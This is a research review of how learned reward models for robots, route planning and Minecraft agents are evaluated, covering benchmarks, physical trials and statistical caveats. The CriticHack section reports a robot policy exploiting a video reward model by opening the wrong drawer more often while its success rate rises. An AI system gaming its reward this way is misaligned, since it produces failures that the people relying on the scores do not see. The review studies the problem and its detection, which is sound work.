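*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) was an early attempt by Hejna and Sadigh to reduce the number of queries to what a person could answer. They trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks, then adapted it to a new task with a few more comparisons. They reported needing 20 times less feedback in Meta-World and also demonstrated the method on a Franka Panda arm.

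Luu and colleagues used even fewer labels in the physical test of VOTP, their method for extending a few preference labels to thousands of unlabelled clips. The two tasks were lifting a banana and opening a drawer. For each task, they steered a Sawyer arm by keyboard through 50 demonstrations, half of which succeeded. A person then compared five pairs of clips for the banana task and ten for the drawer task. The policies used camera images and the arm's own measurements, and learned only from the recordings.

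| Task | Imitating the recordings | Reward from the human labels alone | VOTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift Banana | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Drawer Open | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to establish most of these differences. If VOTP and the reward from labels alone were equally good at lifting the banana, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would occur about 35% of the time. The evidence that VOTP beats imitation on that task is stronger, because a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur only about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. None of the gaps on the drawer task is convincing.

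Luu and colleagues show a recording of a failed attempt to lift a banana. The reward learned from the human labels alone gave high scores to the failed part, whereas VOTP's reward clearly separated the recording from a successful one.

As a useful control, the person could have marked each of the 50 recordings as a success or a failure. This would have taken little time and given the offline algorithm a reward close to the true one. The zero-reward control from the simulated tasks would also have helped.

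Lee and colleagues compared learned rewards with a person's reward more directly. They used reinforcement learning on a WidowX arm to improve a policy already trained on demonstrations from many tasks. In one condition, a person gave a reward of 1 for each successful episode and 0 otherwise. In the others, a model graded each episode from 1 to 5 from video. The models were their own RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for reasoning about robots.

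| Reward during training | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, which is enough to show that RoboReward 8B was better than Gemini for the monkey task, but the gap between the person and RoboReward 8B (15 successes against 10) could easily be due to chance. The trials measure finished policies, so they give little evidence of how much the result would vary across repeated training runs.

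The person's reward isn't quite a true reward either, because it has only two values, while the models can give credit for partial progress. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that a learned five-level reward trained policies much faster than a learned success-or-failure reward. If the person had used the same five grades, the gap between the person's reward and the models' might have been wider.

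### How benchmarks grade reward models on video

Unlike B-Pref's reward networks, the models in these experiments take a video and a written instruction as input, and the same model can score attempts at many tasks. A benchmark can therefore test them without a robot, by checking whether their scores for recorded attempts agree with reference labels.

Lee and colleagues had to create most of the failures for their benchmark, because public robot recordings are mainly successful demonstrations. They used two methods:

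- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at cleaning the pot, or partial progress towards putting the pepper on a shelf.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot appeared to stop partway.

The data also include natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people set tasks for robot policies and score the results from 0 to 100. A model checked the generated labels, then a person checked every example in the test set and discarded those with unjustified labels. The final benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, each graded from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

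Accuracy is measured by the error, the average distance between the model's grade and the reference grade. Always guessing 3 would give an error of 1.2 if the five grades were equally common. RoboReward 8B came first of 22 models with an error of 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. On the 1,000 RoboArena episodes, their errors were 0.768, 0.862 and 1.028, in the same order.

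Part of RoboReward's lead may reflect how Lee and colleagues built the test. When they trained their smaller model without artificial failures, its error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed (0.806 with them and 0.797 without). They conclude that artificial failures help a model generalise across robots and scenes. But the rest of the benchmark contains failures generated by the same method, so the model may also have learned to recognise failures made that way. Testing it on natural failures from many kinds of robot would separate the two explanations.

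Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, also used RoboArena, but tested only whether reward models ranked attempts at the same task in the same order as the human evaluators. This avoids deciding what a grade of 3 means. For simple picking and placing, three reward models matched the human order on 72% to 77% of pairs. For tasks that involve a tool, they matched it on only 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%.

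In one example from Tian and colleagues, a robot told to lift a lid and set it down without touching a bowl knocked the bowl, but all three reward models gave it high rewards. Another robot spilled nuts beside a plate while pouring them, and two of the models kept raising its score. They argue that reward models need more recordings of bad behaviour, and found that showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people.

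The exact agreement figures call for some caution. Tian and colleagues sum a model's rewards over all the frames of an attempt, so if attempts differ in length, a slow robot can collect more reward than a quick one that does the job equally well. It would also help to know how often two human evaluators agree on the tool tasks, since we can't expect a model to agree with people more reliably than they agree with each other.

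### Progress is not the same as elapsed time

A common metric for robot reward models is value-order correlation, which measures whether a model's scores rise over the course of a video of a successful attempt. Liang and colleagues point out that a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect result. They designed their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, around cases where time passes but the task doesn't progress.

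The videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot, so the failures are real. Each task has a written list of conditions that earn credit, such as the right object being in the right place. Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when a condition was met or lost. A program turned these marks into a score over time. If a robot puts three books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, the score falls to zero.

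Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows a few of them. Final ranking measures how well a model's last score agrees with the true completion of each attempt, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | Final ranking | Share of real falls detected | Share of predicted falls that were real |
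|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | none predicted |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the whole video | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The best models are useful for sorting finished attempts. Three evaluators gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. None reliably detected lost progress. Misplaced objects were particularly hard to detect, because the robot's movements look like success unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

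A model's published score also depends on the prompt and on how researchers select frames. When they showed GPT-6.1 Sol two frames at a time instead of the whole video, it detected 36% of the falls, but only 33% of the falls it predicted were real.

No evaluator had an output for an insufficient camera view. When no view showed the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still predicted progress. Extra cameras helped the models designed to take each view as a separate input. All five such models that Liang and colleagues tested with three synchronised cameras performed better with a poor main view and two other views than with one good view alone.

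Whether these weaknesses matter depends on how the scores are used. Picking the best of 100 recordings requires only a good final ranking. Training an agent on the scores is more demanding, because the agent can exploit errors in them.

### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

Lee and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it, across several versions of their model and three simulated tasks. On the physical arm, they compared two reward models, and the policy trained on the more accurate one did better on both tasks. Two models are very little evidence for a general relationship, and a success rate doesn't show what the robot does when it fails.

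*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated those failures in a simulated arm trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training used scores from Robometer, a video-based reward model. The simulator recorded whether the arm opened the middle drawer, a different one or none.

After training on Robometer's scores, the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer and failed the task rose by 10.9 percentage points, even though Robometer seemed to pass the usual checks. It scored a successful attempt by the starting policy above a failed one in 85% of pairs, and training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

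Robometer's high accuracy came mainly from easy cases. Most failed attempts achieved very little, and Robometer gave them low scores. It ranked a success above a failure involving the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps the new policy close to the old one. The chance of each outcome changes according to

new chance ∝ old chance × average of exp(score / β),

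where β is larger when training stays closer to the old policy. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time, with an average score of 0.64, and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time, with an average score of 0.61. The other failures must have averaged about 0.18, since the overall average was 0.32. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt gets exactly the average score for its outcome, and β is 0.5. The formula then raises successes to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures to about 23%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher.

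This suggests a check before training, in which researchers run the starting policy, label the outcomes, and see whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. The check gave the right prediction in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one block-stacking task, it predicted that only one of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, while the share fell to zero in the other two. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

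They then ran the drawer policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row after the first combines three training runs with 40 trials each. They alternated between most of the policies so that slow changes in the robot would affect those policies about equally.

| Reward used for training in simulation | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy, 120 trials) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
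| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The last row shows the results of a fix. After each simulated attempt, the researchers returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered new images and scored those with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward. The fix requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it would not help with training directly on a real robot arm.

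This is the largest of the physical tests here, but it covers only one task on one robot, and the difference in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and task completion still has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points. Even so, it is good evidence that a success rate can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common. The researchers found this because they had a known outcome to compare against, which is an argument for keeping simulators when evaluating rewards meant for real robots.

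### Route planning at the scale of a map

A much larger practical test of inverse reinforcement learning is route planning, in which people provide demonstrations by driving. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), the states are hundreds of millions of road segments, an action is a choice at a junction, and the unknown reward reflects what drivers care about besides travel time.

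Standard methods require too much computation at this size because they repeatedly work out how a driver would behave from every point on the map. Barnes and colleagues compressed the road network, divided it by region and introduced receding horizon inverse planning. For the first few steps from each point, this method uses a detailed model in which drivers choose among routes with different probabilities. Beyond that horizon, it assumes they take the single best route, which requires much less computation. Researchers can lengthen the horizon for accuracy or shorten it for speed.

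No formula gives the true return of a journey, so the main score is the route-match rate, the share of real trips that exactly match the route the system recommends. The learned reward improved this rate by a relative 16% to 24%, depending on the type of vehicle. For example, if the old system had matched 50 of every 100 trips, the new one would match between 58 and 62.

Exact matching counts a route as a complete mismatch even if the driver leaves the recommended route only for the last 100 metres to reach a car park. It also counts a match when a driver follows the app's advice without thinking, so the demonstrations partly reflect the system that produced the advice. The score does not measure how much worse a mismatched route would have been.

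Google's account of the project gives an example of a learned reward compensating for a map error. A road in Nottingham had a gate that was almost never closed, but the map data treated the road as private, so the system sent drivers on a detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the method learned a large positive reward for it. This fixed the recommendation, though the reward reflects the map error more than a preference for that road. If the gate later closed for good, the system would keep steering drivers towards the road until somebody retrained it or corrected the map.

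The project is strong evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can work with real people's behaviour at a very large scale, but weaker evidence that the learned rewards are right, because many different rewards can lead to the same recommended route.

### Human judges in Minecraft

Some tasks have neither a reward formula nor a natural record of what people prefer. The BASALT competition, which began in 2021, uses four such tasks in the video game Minecraft: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house that suits the village. Entrants receive written descriptions and human demonstrations, but no reward function.

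Human judges watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and decide which did better. The organisers convert these judgements into ratings with TrueSkill, a system developed for matching players in online games. It works like Elo, but each rating also has a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as judges compare the agent with more opponents.

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft*, by Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, describes the winning entry in 2021, which relied heavily on its designers' knowledge of the game. The designers divided each task into stages by hand, trained a network to recognise what was on the screen, and used imitation learning for movement. In the 2022 competition, human players still received much higher ratings than the best agents, as Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues report in *Towards Solving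 Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*.

These results measure progress on the tasks, but not the quality of a learned reward. An entrant can win without learning a reward. If an agent learns one and builds a poor house, the lack of a true reward makes it harder to tell whether the learned reward or the training was at fault.

Judging is also slow. An attempt can last three minutes in the cave task and twelve in the house task. If judges watch both videos in full, 100 comparisons take up to 10 hours for caves and 40 hours for houses. An agent that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has a true winning rate between about 50% and 70%, so even 100 comparisons may not show which of two similar agents is better. Luck adds to the variation, since one agent may start next to a cave.

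Ratings also depend on the other agents, so if every agent fails to build a house, the best of them will still have the highest rating. The organisers included human players, which helps to show how far the leading agent is from competent play. Milani and colleagues later published a dataset of more than 3,000 detailed human comparisons. It gives new methods a fixed set of opponents, but people still have to judge each new agent.

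### What each design offers in place of a true reward

| Design | What it can measure that a formula can't | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on a physical robot | the effects of real contact, wear and cameras, and whether a person accepts the result | enough runs to detect rare failures, and free exploration |
| Graded robot videos | whether a reward model notices real mistakes | behaviour that appears only after an agent trains on the model |
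| Route matching | agreement with the choices of very many people | the cost of a wrong recommendation, and a clear separation of preference from habit |
| Comparisons by human judges | style, suitability and other qualities that nobody has defined | an absolute scale, cheap repetition and a separate score for the reward |

For safety, the most serious loss is probably the ability to repeat training runs quickly. Showing that a failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. With the training schedule that Lee and colleagues used on their robot arm, those runs would take more than 5,000 episodes, or about 85 hours at a minute each, and testing the trained agents would take longer still. A simulator could run the same episodes overnight, but it would detect only the failures that its designers had thought to measure.
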